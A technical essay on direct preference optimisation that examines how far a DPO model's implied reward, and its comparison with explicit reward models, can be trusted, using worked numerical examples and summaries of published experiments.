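Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. This can happen when different people care about different qualities. No reward can reproduce such a cycle. If each pair is equally common in the data, the best fit gives all three answers the same implied reward and predicts 50% for every pair. If A and B are compared ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the best fit puts A ahead of B by 0.71, with C halfway between them. The ranking then comes from the developer's choice of which pairs to collect.

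An explicit reward model trained on the same choices has the same problem. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy when the Bradley–Terry model holds, and note that the two also match in more general cases. A failure of the Bradley–Terry model is therefore a reason to doubt both kinds of reward.

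### Answers that nobody compared

Real datasets often contain only two of the huge number of possible answers to a prompt. In the three-answer example, suppose annotators compare only A and B. A policy with probabilities of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.90 fits their choices perfectly, and so does one with 0.37, 0.61 and 0.02. The gap between the implied rewards of A and B is 1 in both cases, but C has an implied reward of 1.50 under the first policy and −2.30 under the second.

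In practice, DPO starts from the reference and changes weights that affect many answers at once, so C's score depends on how the network generalises. A simple case shows what can go wrong. Suppose a policy has a single adjustable number θ and gives three answers probabilities proportional to

(e^θ, 1, e^(3θ))

At θ = 0, the reference policy, each response has a probability of one third. Annotators compare only the first two and choose the first 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5. With β = 1, DPO's optimum is θ = 0.5.

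| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Probability after DPO | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Implied reward | −0.37 | −0.87 | 0.63 |

The fit to the recorded choices is perfect, yet the preferred answer has become less likely. The third answer now has the highest implied reward, although no annotator has seen it.

Researchers call this likelihood displacement. Pal et al. and Razin et al. studied it in 2024 by analyzing the effect of individual gradient steps. The KL identity that Rafailov, Hejna et al. used to explain falling implied rewards accounts for the drop in the average but doesn't determine which answers gain the lost probability. The decline is harmless if good answers outside the dataset gain it, but if bad ones do, their implied reward is wrong and the training loss doesn't reflect the error.

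Better coverage would have helped here, since comparisons with the third answer would have corrected its score, but it isn't always enough. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) discuss a proposed coverage condition under which no policy being considered can make any answer more than a fixed number of times as likely as the reference does. They give an example where this limit is three and DPO still learns the wrong ranking.

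### Unanimous choices

When annotators always choose the same answer, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite reward gap between the two answers, and the optimal policy gives the rejected answer zero probability, whatever the value of β. Azar and colleagues point out that, more generally, the KL penalty weakens as preferences approach certainty. On the scale DPO uses, raising a preference from 98% to 99% counts as much as raising one from 50% to 67%.

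Unanimous data can arise even when people disagree. Suppose 80% of annotators would prefer the first of two answers, which corresponds to a true reward gap of 1.39. If three of them label the pair, there is about a 50% chance that all three choose the first answer, and an infinite gap then fits the data best. If only one of them labels the pair, the data are always unanimous, and 20% of the time they favour the answer that most annotators like less.

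Skalse and colleagues reach a related conclusion. Annotators disagree more often about close pairs, so their disagreement reveals how far apart the rewards are, while noise-free comparisons reveal only the order. With noise-free comparisons, the size of the gap in DPO's implied reward therefore depends partly on how long the model trains. When the gap on a unanimous pair reaches 5, the pair's weight in the gradient has fallen to 0.7%, so the gap grows more slowly but doesn't stop growing. A large implied reward may mean only that the model trained on similar pairs for a long time.

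This also undermines the condition that training reaches the minimum. When each pair has one label, the loss has no minimum at any finite gap. Hu and colleagues proved that if developers stop early, the link between policy and reward no longer strictly holds. So on real data, developers can't satisfy this condition and wouldn't want to come close to satisfying it.

The same infinite gaps can arise with explicit reward models. Azar and colleagues suggest that the problem is less severe there because developers regularise the reward models, which leaves them underfitted and keeps their scores finite. The policy then trains on moderate scores, and the KL penalty still constrains it. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise, although early stopping can partly compensate.

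As a remedy, Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces DPO's loss for each pair with

(log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2β))²

The gap between the log-ratios now has a finite target, so it no longer grows without limit when the data are unanimous. IPO doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model. At its optimum, β times the log-ratio equals the answer's average win rate against the answers in the data, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. If the data in the three-answer example come from the reference policy, these win rates are 0.35 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.76 for C. The order is the same, but the gaps are 0.21 and 0.19 instead of 1 each. β times the log-ratio therefore measures a different quantity after IPO than after DPO.

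### When the policy cannot express the reward

DPO's derivation lets each answer's probability vary freely, as long as the probabilities add up to one. In a talk, *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan describes this ideal as a model in which one can "wiggle each output probability independently". But a real language model has a fixed number of weights, and changing one weight affects the probabilities of many answers.

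Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO then finds the closest available approximation to the true reward. Among all implied rewards that the policy can express, it chooses the one that minimises

Σ n(x,y,y′) · KL(true preference ‖ predicted preference)

where n is the number of times each pair appears in the data. If the policy can express the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt, these counts don't matter, because one policy fits every pair. Otherwise, DPO fits common pairs at the expense of rare ones.

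Their example has one prompt and three answers with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so the second answer is the best. The policy has a single parameter and gives the answers probabilities proportional to

(e^θ, e^(−θ), 1)

The reference policy has θ = 0, which gives the answers equal probabilities and an expected reward of 1. Up to a shared constant, the implied rewards are (α, −α, 0), where α = βθ. Almost all the comparisons are between answers 1 and 3. Annotators prefer answer 1 by a reward gap of 1, so DPO sets α close to 1. But raising the implied reward of answer 1 lowers that of answer 2 by the same amount. The learned reward is therefore about (1, −1, 0), which ranks answer 2 last even though it is the best answer. Annotators prefer answer 2 to answer 1 in 73% of comparisons, but the implied reward predicts 12%.

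The expected true reward is

(e^θ + 2e^(−θ)) / (1 + e^θ + e^(−θ))

which is below 1 whenever θ is positive. The table shows what happens at β = 1 with different data, and what RLHF would do with the same policy if it had the true reward.

| Training | θ | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference) | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, almost only pair 1–3 | 1 | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
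| DPO, all pairs equally common | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −1 | 9% | 67% | 24% | 1.42 |

If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO makes the policy worse than the reference once the pair 1–3 makes up more than about 65% of the data. This happens even though the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, every answer appears in the comparisons, the data is unlimited, and training reaches the optimum. The failure is more severe than likelihood displacement, in which the preferred and rejected answers' probabilities move in the same direction, because here the best answer loses probability while a worse one gains it.

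RLHF avoids this in the example because its reward model can give each answer a separate score, and the policy's limits matter only in the second stage. But a reward model is also a network with a limited number of weights. If it could express only scores of the form (α, −α, 0), it would make the same mistake. Gopalan and colleagues' claim that RLHF never lowers the expected reward depends on the reward model having learned the reward accurately.

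RLHF's policy has the highest expected reward in the table, but its implied reward ranks the answers 2, 3, 1, when the true order is 2, 1, 3. It reverses the pair 1–3 because scores of the form (α, −α, 0) always put answer 3 in the middle. A developer therefore can't infer from a policy's good performance that its log-ratios rank every pair correctly.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number δ to the implied reward of each answer in the training data. These numbers could fit any preferences on their own and leave the policy untrained, so a constraint limits them to changes in reward that would not affect RLHF's policy, at least for policies close to the reference. In the example, the constraint makes δ equal for answers 1 and 2. The true reward then splits into two parts:

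(1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0)

The policy expresses the first part and δ supplies the second. This gives θ = −0.5/β, whichever pairs are most common.

AuxDPO is guaranteed to match RLHF when β is large enough to keep the policy near the reference, and how large that is depends on the size of the rewards. In the example, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.050 at β = 10 and RLHF gives −0.053. At β = 1, they give −0.5 and −1, so AuxDPO moves in the right direction but only half as far as RLHF.

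AuxDPO also changes what counts as the learned reward, because it fits the log-ratio plus δ to the preferences. The log-ratio alone still ranks answer 1 below answer 3. Since δ has values only for answers in the training data, the complete reward can't be computed for a new answer.

Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one set of tests, they trained the models on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. In the other, they trained and tested on separate parts of the same benchmark. They measured accuracy as how often a model scored the better of two answers higher. AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 comparisons. With UltraFeedback and RewardBench 2, it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 32% relative to the untrained model, compared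 with 14% for DPO. For Qwen3 0.6B, accuracy rose by 18% with AuxDPO and fell by 8% with DPO. IPO beat AuxDPO in one test, with Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU-Pro.

The models also generated better answers. After training on UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39.3% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly with AuxDPO and 27.1% with DPO, compared with 25.4% before training. The experiments don't include RLHF, so they can't show whether AuxDPO reaches the policy it is meant to reach. The tests with pairs of answers also compare the policy's scores without subtracting the reference's, so they don't measure the accuracy of the implied reward.

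It is less clear that AuxDPO works for the reason its derivation gives. When Gopalan and colleagues allowed only a small part of the network to change, AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO, as one would expect if DPO's problem is a lack of flexibility. But a fully trainable model has far more parameters than there are answers in the data. It can usually fit the recorded choices without δ, and the exact constraint would then force every δ to zero. For large models, they enforce the constraint only approximately, on small batches, and keep δ from vanishing. Some of the improvement may therefore come from δ reducing the pressure to widen the gap on each pair, which would also reduce overfitting to unanimous labels.

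## How well does the implied reward rank answers it was not trained on?

A limited policy can learn the wrong ranking even from unlimited comparisons. Real datasets are finite, so a developer who uses the implied reward to filter new answers also needs it to generalise to answers that appeared in no training pair. Researchers usually measure this by accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the annotators' preferred answer has the higher score. A tie counts as half, so guessing gives 50%.

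The accuracy of a single DPO model is hard to interpret, because a low figure could come from a weak base model or poor data. A fairer test compares the model with an explicit reward model trained from the same language model, on the same pairs, with the same loss. Published comparisons differ in how closely they match these conditions.

### Early signs of a gap

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit reward models and DPO models from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They used three preference datasets: UltraFeedback, labelled by GPT-4, and Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, labelled by people. Both methods used the same base models, data and type of loss, but their training settings differed because the researchers tuned each method separately. The explicit models trained for one epoch, and the DPO models for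 two epochs at a lower learning rate.

On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit reward model was more accurate than the implied reward in 52% of the experiments. On pairs from other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. The implied reward trailed by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most. With Gemma 7B trained on HH-RLHF, the implied reward was more accurate on held-out HH-RLHF pairs (75.3% to 71.7%) but less accurate on pairs from other datasets (66.3% to 68.3%).

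Lin and colleagues also tested Gemma 2B on RewardBench, a collection of test sets for chat, safety and reasoning. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit model scored 69.4% and the implied reward 63.8%. The implied reward did better when the training data came from Chatbot Arena, scoring 60.1% to the explicit model's 56.3%.

### A matched comparison

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, matched the training settings as well. They took six instruction-tuned Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained each in two ways, as an explicit reward model and with DPO, on the same 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They repeated this with three random seeds. Both methods ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly, so any difference on new pairs comes from generalisation.

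Each test used 200 pairs. One set came from UltraFeedback. For three others, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the answers or translated them into French or Spanish. The remaining sets covered maths and code, which are very different from most of the training data. Six models and three seeds gave 18 comparisons per test. Razin and colleagues counted a difference of up to one percentage point as a tie.

| Test | Explicit accuracy | Implied accuracy | Explicit wins | Ties | Implied wins |
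|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 72.2% | 16.7% | 11.1% |
| Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 88.9% | 11.1% | 0% |
| RewardBench maths | 51.3% | 73.7% | 22.2% | 0% | 77.8% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 38.9% | 22.2% | 38.9% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 0% | 27.8% | 72.2% |

The explicit reward models ranked the original and paraphrased answers more accurately than the implied reward in every comparison. Bad paraphrases are an unlikely cause, since only one of the 40 checked by hand changed the meaning. But on maths and code, the implied reward did as well or better. The title of Razin and colleagues' paper is therefore too broad if read as a claim about all new data. They leave open why the implied reward does better on these tests.

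The gap on ordinary held-out answers may also depend on the amount of training data. It is more than 10 points here, with 2,000 training pairs, but Lin and colleagues found gaps of less than 3 points on UltraFeedback, with about 100,000 pairs. The two experiments used different models and settings, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Razin and colleagues then trained the same six models on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of right and wrong solutions to maths problems. Both kinds of reward ranked about 97% of held-out RewardMATH pairs correctly. On RewardBench's maths pairs, which have a different form, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implied reward 51.5%. The implied reward had scored higher on these same pairs, 73.7%, after training on general chat, which suggests that in the maths training it had learned features specific to RewardMATH's solutions. On code, the implied reward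 again scored higher than the explicit models, 74.0% to 60.4%.

Accuracy depends only on the order of the two answers' scores. Razin and colleagues also measured the gap between the scores, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores from the same model. This normalized gap was larger for the explicit reward models in every category, for example 1.01 against 0.81 for the implicit ones on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. But the standard deviation is taken over answers to different prompts, so it includes differences between prompts that the preferences don't determine. A smaller normalized gap could reflect more of this variation rather than smaller gaps between good and bad answers.

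### Why a paraphrase can lose reward

Before choosing a token, a language model converts the text so far into a long list of numbers, its hidden representation h. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An explicit reward model multiplies the representation of the finished answer by a list of weights u and adds up the results:

r(x,y) = u · h(x,y)

Suppose that training changes only u. After one small step on a pair of answers to the prompt x, the score of a new answer y′ to a prompt x′ changes by

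η · g · h(x′,y′) · (h(x,y_w) − h(x,y_l))

where η is the learning rate and g is the pair's weight in the gradient. The words of the new answer matter only through its representation. If training favours "yes" over "no", and the representation of "certainly" is closer to that of "yes", the score of "certainly" rises too.

The implied reward uses the same representations, but with a separate list of weights for each token in the language model's vocabulary. Multiplying a token's list by h gives its logit. Training on "yes" and "no" as one-token answers changes the lists for those two tokens but not the list for "certainly". In the following example, four answers start with equal probability, β is 1, and training raises the logit of "yes" by 1 and lowers that of "no" by 1.

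| Answer | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | +1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| no | −1 | 0.25 | 0.07 | −1.24 |
| certainly | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.24 |
| nope | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.24 |

The implied reward for "certainly" falls even though it means the same as the preferred answer, "yes". Probabilities must add up to one, and "yes" has gained more than "no" has lost, so the remaining answers must lose probability overall. "Certainly" also ends up with the same implied reward as "nope", so the implied reward can't rank the two.

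Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for one-token answers and fixed representations. The implied reward's accuracy on pairs of tokens that never appeared as training answers stays at exactly 50%, however long training lasts. An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs can do better. Its weights turn towards the direction that separates the preferred and rejected training answers by the widest margin, and it eventually ranks correctly every new pair that this direction ranks correctly. The number of such pairs depends on how well the representations capture meaning.

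In longer answers, tokens that never appeared in training can also move relative to one another. The change in a new answer's implied reward is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new answer and one from a training answer. For a preferred training answer, each pair contributes the similarity of the two preceding texts, measured by the product of their representations, times a coefficient:

ρ = [1 if the tokens are the same, otherwise 0]

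− π(new token | text before the training token)

− π(training token | text before the new token)

+ Σ_a π(a | text before the new token) · π(a | text before the training token)

Suppose the two preceding texts are similar, and after each the model gives "yes" and "certainly" a probability of 0.4 each and spreads the rest thinly over many other tokens. The sum in the last line is then about 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. If the training token and the new token are both "yes", the coefficient is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.32 = 0.52, so training on the preferred answer raises the new answer's reward. If the training token is "yes" and the new token is "certainly", the coefficient is −0.4 − 0.4 + 0.32 = −0.48, and the reward falls almost as strongly. Words that could easily replace each other in similar texts have the most negative coefficients, and a paraphrase consists largely of such words. Rejected answers have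 the opposite effect, so training against "no" can raise the reward of "nope".

Whether a whole paraphrase gains or loses depends on all the token pairs together. The derivation also assumes that the representations stay fixed, but training normally changes them, so Razin and colleagues trained every weight in their experiments.

One of these experiments isolates the effect. The prompts ask whether the model agrees with a statement, and the preferred answers express agreement in phrases such as "A truthful reply is yes". The explicit reward models and the implied reward both ranked these phrases perfectly, even for new prompts. Razin and colleagues then replaced the phrases with paraphrases. The explicit reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implied reward was right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

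The choice of phrases may partly explain why the reversal was so complete. The new phrases for agreement begin with "My response would be", and "My" had opened a rejected training answer, "My judgement: no", but no preferred one. The new phrases for disagreement begin with "I", which had opened no training answer. The theory still predicts this kind of reliance on tokens, but ordinary paraphrases are unlikely to be so unfavourable. On the paraphrased UltraFeedback answers, the implied reward's accuracy stayed above 50%.

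Razin and colleagues also tested two other possible causes of the gap with Llama 3.1 8B. The implied reward uses the representations of unfinished text, while an explicit reward model uses only the final representation. An explicit model that averaged all the representations still did better on paraphrases. Leaving the reference policy out of the implied reward didn't close the gap either.

A third kind of reward model puts the prompt and answer into a question about whether the answer is correct and uses the language model's probability of replying "Yes" as the score. This score is also a token probability, but its accuracy averaged 66.6% on the paraphrased and translated answers, close to the explicit models' 66.5% and well above the implied reward's 60.2%. The implied reward's weakness therefore seems to come from scoring an answer by the probabilities of its own tokens, not from using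 token probabilities in general.

### Does DPO have to learn to write good answers?

A competing explanation is that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Most people can check a completed sudoku faster than they can solve it. An explicit reward model only has to judge answers, while a DPO-trained model also has to generate them. If the DPO-trained model had to learn to produce good answers before it could recognise them, we would expect its implied reward to be less accurate on tasks where good answers are hard to produce.

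Razin and colleagues prove that the implied reward can rank correct answers above incorrect ones even when the policy rarely generates correct answers. Suppose the reference policy produces a correct solution once in a million attempts, and DPO multiplies the probability of every correct solution relative to every incorrect one by e ≈ 2.7. The implied reward of each correct solution is then β higher than that of each incorrect one, so the ranking is perfect, but the policy still succeeds fewer than three times in a million attempts.

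The proof shows that such a policy exists, but not that training finds it. To test whether training does, Razin and colleagues used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. A proposed route is easy to check, because each step only has to follow an existing connection, but no known method finds such routes efficiently in all large networks. The researchers trained Pythia 1B on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one correct and one incorrect route, and tested it on 200 more.

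The implied reward reached an accuracy of 0.993 on the test pairs, compared with 0.980 for an explicit reward model with the same base model, data and loss. The difference is only two or three test pairs, so it doesn't show that the implied reward is better at this task. Yet when the DPO model generated one route for each of the 1,200 networks, none was correct. Together, these results are clear evidence that the implied reward can rank answers well when its policy can't produce them.

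The task may be easier than checking routes in general. Each network contains one complete route and includes each other possible connection with a probability of 20%, so it has about 17 of the 45 possible connections. If the incorrect routes are random orderings of the points, about six of their ten steps use a connection that doesn't exist, so a model could recognise most of these routes without checking every step. Routes with a single wrong step would be a harder test.

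A 2025 workshop paper, *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, attributes DPO's weaker generalisation to the difficulty of generating good answers, an explanation that Razin and colleagues reject. It also reports that the DPO objective needs a larger model to fit the data well. Closer to Razin and colleagues' view, it argues that a large vocabulary with many rare tokens makes learning inefficient because DPO works on token probabilities. The paper proposes removing the log-softmax, which turns logits into log-probabilities, and reports that the implied reward then works better.

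Razin and colleagues' result counts against the claim that an accurate implied reward requires a good generator. It doesn't rule out that DPO needs a larger model or learns slowly about rare tokens. They also accept that the difficulty of generation may help explain why DPO and RLHF policies differ in quality, which is separate from how accurately the two rewards rank given answers.

Their analysis also suggests that removing the log-softmax would stop training from lowering the reward of a preferred answer's paraphrases, but would not make the reward generalise to them through meaning. On the simplest reading of this change, the score becomes the sum of the answer's logits, compared with those of the reference. With fixed representations, the coefficient ρ is then 1 for identical tokens and 0 for different ones. In the example, "certainly" would no longer lose reward when "yes" gains it,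 but it would still tie with "nope".

In DPO, the policy determines the reward, but this would no longer hold if the reward were the sum of logits. Adding the same number to every logit at some position changes that sum but leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so two models with identical probabilities could have different rewards.

### Length as a cue

Length is another superficial feature that a reward can pick up from preference data. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF and on the Reddit summaries. Preferred answers were about 5% longer than rejected ones in HH-RLHF and about 8% longer in the summaries, but the DPO models' answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data.

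Length explained 30–46% of the variance in the implied reward on the policy's own answers, but had little or no correlation with it on answers from the preference datasets. Park and colleagues conclude that the policy's long answers come from a bias that appears only outside the training distribution. A check on held-out pairs from the same dataset would therefore miss it.

Some of this correlation with length could arise without any bias in the ranking. On a policy's own answers, the average implied reward is β times the KL divergence from the reference, and that divergence is a sum over tokens. Prompts that call for long answers will therefore tend to have higher averages than prompts that call for short ones, even if length doesn't affect how the reward ranks answers to the same prompt. If the regression combines answers to different prompts, this difference will appear as an effect of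 length. Comparing long and short answers to the same prompt would separate this difference from a bias in the ranking.

Park and colleagues didn't test an explicit reward model, so their results can't show which kind of reward has the stronger bias. Earlier research had already found that RLHF with explicit reward models produces overlong answers. For DPO, they propose subtracting a penalty α|y| from the reward in the original objective, where |y| is the answer's length in tokens. The quantity that DPO fits to the preferences then becomes

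β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + α|y|

The log-ratio alone now represents the reward minus the length penalty, so a developer has to add α|y| back to predict the annotators' choices. The penalty brought generated answers much closer in length to the SFT model's. But the implied reward of the policy's own answers still correlated strongly with their length.

### When the right answer depends on the prompt

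A more recent benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), tests whether a reward responds to what a user asks for. Each of its 1,097 items has four answers to the same task in different styles, such as a terse legal definition and a casual explanation for teenagers. For each answer, a language model wrote a prompt that the answer fits best of the four, and each prompt has two paraphrases. Because every answer is right for some prompts and wrong for others, a reward that ignored the prompt would rank exactly 50% of pairs correctly, however well it measured general quality.

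The DPO version of Tülu 3 8B averaged 55.4%, only about five points above the 50% expected from guessing. The explicit reward model from the Tülu 3 project averaged 62.7%, and the best explicit model listed, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, averaged 70.0%. When the models had to pick the best of all four answers, where guessing succeeds 25% of the time, they scored 31.1%, 39.3% and 49.2%, respectively.

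These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reward's form. The Skywork model has a different base model and different training data. The two Tülu models share a base model, but Zhou and Li don't establish that they trained on the same preferences, so the seven-point difference between them could partly reflect different training data. The results are more useful for choosing between existing models. The benchmark also consists of text written by language models, and its rankings might change with prompts and answers written by people.

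### Inaccurate rewards are still rewards

A function can rank answers inaccurately and still be a reward. After training on chat, the explicit reward models in Razin and colleagues' experiment ranked RewardBench's maths pairs correctly only 51.3% of the time, but each model still gave every prompt and answer a fixed score that a reinforcement-learning algorithm could have maximised. Similarly, a designer who wants an agent to leave a maze but types +1 instead of −1 for each step has still written a reward function, even though it makes the agent wander for ever.

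The policy is optimal for the implied reward, no matter how inaccurate that reward is. In the example with four answers, the score of −0.24 for "certainly" correctly shows that training made the word less likely, but a developer who wants to know whether people would prefer "certainly" to "nope" needs other evidence.

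## Can the implied reward be taken out and optimised again?

The implied reward is portable, like the reward of −1 per step in the maze, only if it can be used apart from the policy that defines it. The first step is to freeze that policy. A program with fixed copies of the DPO model π and its reference π_ref can compute β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for any answer y to a prompt x, and this reward function doesn't change while a new policy π′ trains on it. The new policy will inherit any errors in the reward.

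### The same objective gives the same policy

Suppose a developer trains π′ on the frozen reward with the same reference and the same β. The log π_ref terms in the reward and the penalty cancel, which leaves

E_π′[β log(π/π_ref)] − β KL(π′ ‖ π_ref) = −β KL(π′ ‖ π)

The highest possible score is zero, and only π′ = π reaches it. Reinforcement learning on the implied reward is therefore an indirect way of copying the DPO model. A larger network for π′ doesn't help, because its target is still the DPO model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

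Park and colleagues use this result to explain why DPO models write overlong answers. They argue that because the policy is optimal for the implied reward, any exploitation by the policy must come from the reward. But every policy is optimal for its own implied reward, so the result can't show that the reward caused the long answers.

### A different β

The outcome changes if the new penalty has a different coefficient, β′. Putting the frozen reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

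π′(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^(β/β′)

A smaller β′ exaggerates every change that DPO made to the reference, and a larger β′ reduces it. The table applies the formula to the earlier three-answer example, where the reference probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and DPO used β = 1.

| New coefficient β′ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.322 | 0.353 |
| 1 (the DPO policy) | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
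| 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 |
| Close to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Optimising the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2 would produce the same rows, because the implied rewards differ from them by the same 1.03 for every answer. A developer can therefore use a DPO model to find the right policy for another β without going back to the preference data. One way to approximate that policy is to sample several answers from π and pick one at random, weighting each by (π/π_ref)^(β/β′ − 1).

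Optimising the implied reward again amplifies DPO's errors along with its other changes. In the earlier example of a policy with one adjustable number, DPO raised the probability of an answer that no annotator had seen from 33% to 63%. Optimising again with β′ = 0.5 would raise it to 84%.

### Choosing one token at a time

The formula for β′ applies to whole answers. It can fail if a developer applies it to each token separately, or picks the token with the highest log-ratio at each step. Suppose again that every answer is a or b followed by c or d, the reference is uniform and β is 1, but the rewards are now −4 for "ac", 1.5 for "ad", and 1 for "bc" and "bd".

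| Answer | Reward | Log-ratio of first token | Log-ratio of second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ac | −4 | −0.099 | −4.811 | −4.910 |
| ad | 1.5 | −0.099 | 0.689 | 0.590 |
| bc | 1 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |
| bd | 1 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |

The totals correctly rank "ad" first. But "b" has the higher log-ratio at the first step, so a greedy choice earns a reward of 1 instead of 1.5. After "a", the policy has to choose "d" almost every time to avoid the reward of −4. The reference chooses "d" only half the time, so the policy incurs a penalty of about 0.69, which reduces the value of "a" to 0.81.

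With a smaller penalty, *a* would be the better start. At β′ = 0.1, the optimal policy chooses *a* 99% of the time. Raising each token's ratio to the tenth power and renormalising at every step chooses *a* only 13% of the time. Because the reference is uniform here, this is the same as sampling from the DPO model at a temperature of 0.1. Lowering the temperature, a common way to make a model's output less random, is therefore not equivalent to training with a smaller β.

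### Searching with a DPO model

Beam search is less short-sighted than a greedy choice because it keeps the k most probable unfinished texts, extends each by a token, and again keeps the k most probable. With two beams, it would find "ad" in the example, since it would keep both "a" and "b" after the first token. The DPO policy gives "ad" a probability of 45%, against 27% each for "bc" and "bd".

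Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show what such a search maximises. If the policy is optimal, then for the first K tokens of an answer

Σ_t [r(s_t,a_t) + β log π_ref(a_t|s_t)] + V(text so far) = V(x) + β Σ_t log π(a_t|s_t)

V(x) is the same for every answer to the prompt, so the most probable text also has the highest sum of reward, reference term and remaining value. Other search methods train a separate network to estimate V, but a DPO model's probabilities already include it. However, the reference term can outweigh the reward. In the earlier case where the reference strongly favoured the worst answer and the rewards were close together, the worst answer remained the most probable after DPO, so a perfect search would return it.

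"From r to Q*" (2024) tested beam search on Pythia 2.8B models trained with DPO on Reddit summaries, using three values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries that annotators had preferred. Five beams improved the win rate by 10–15% over a single beam. With more beams, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour longer summaries.

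They interpret the decline as over-optimisation of the learned reward. That is plausible, but it doesn't fully explain the length, because each extra token can only lower a text's probability. The search can select a long text only if most of its tokens are nearly certain, as in repetitive text, or if the software corrects for length. The experiment therefore supports using a moderate search with a DPO model but doesn't establish why a wider search fails.

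Limiting which answers the search can reach may help. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues point to V-STaR, a method where one model generates several chains of reasoning and a DPO-trained model ranks them. They suspect that drawing the candidates from another model makes it harder to exploit errors in the reward.

### A different starting model

One can also keep the frozen reward and start from another language model. If π_new is the new starting point and β stays the same, the optimal policy is

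π′(y|x) ∝ π_new(y|x) · π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)

In the three-answer example, a new model with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 would move to 0.04, 0.11 and 0.86. Answer C gains probability, as it should given its original reward of 2. The frozen reward still uses the old reference, which avoids the earlier mistake of replacing the reference inside the log-ratio.

*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula to improve a large model without training it. The method takes a small model before and after fine-tuning, computes the log-ratio for each possible next token, and adds it to the large model's log-probabilities. In the paper's illustration, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small fine-tuned model has learned that the answer should be a place, but not which one. The large untuned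 model has learned the facts but gives a high probability to his year of birth. Adding the log-ratio shifts the large model towards places, and it names the right city.

They tested the method on the Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon families, with 256 prompts from each of two datasets and GPT-4 as the judge. On average, combining a small model's fine-tuning with a large base model gave nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy that came from fully fine-tuning the large model. Helpfulness depended more on the size of the fine-tuned model. A small model's log-ratio thus seems to transfer some of the effects of fine-tuning, but with the small model's limits. They also mixed two log-ratios in different proportions to trade helpfulness against harmlessness, much as a designer might weight two rewards.

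None of these models was trained with DPO. The Vicuna and Falcon chat models learned from example conversations, and Llama-2-chat from examples and RLHF. The method can be applied to them because any fine-tuned model has an implied reward relative to its base. The results are good evidence that log-ratios can transfer between models, but they don't test whether preferences learned with DPO transfer.

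The method also only approximates the optimal policy, because it normalises the probabilities at each token instead of over whole answers. In the original two-token example, the rewards were 0, 2, 1 and 1, and the log-ratio of a was 0.194. Suppose the large model follows a with c 90% of the time, while the small model's reference does so 50% of the time. Adding the small model's log-ratios makes the large model choose a 61% of the time. The optimal policy for the large model would choose a 38% of the time, because the large model would have to change more to continue reliably with d. The small model's log-ratio for a still reflects how the small reference would continue.

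### When actions lead somewhere else

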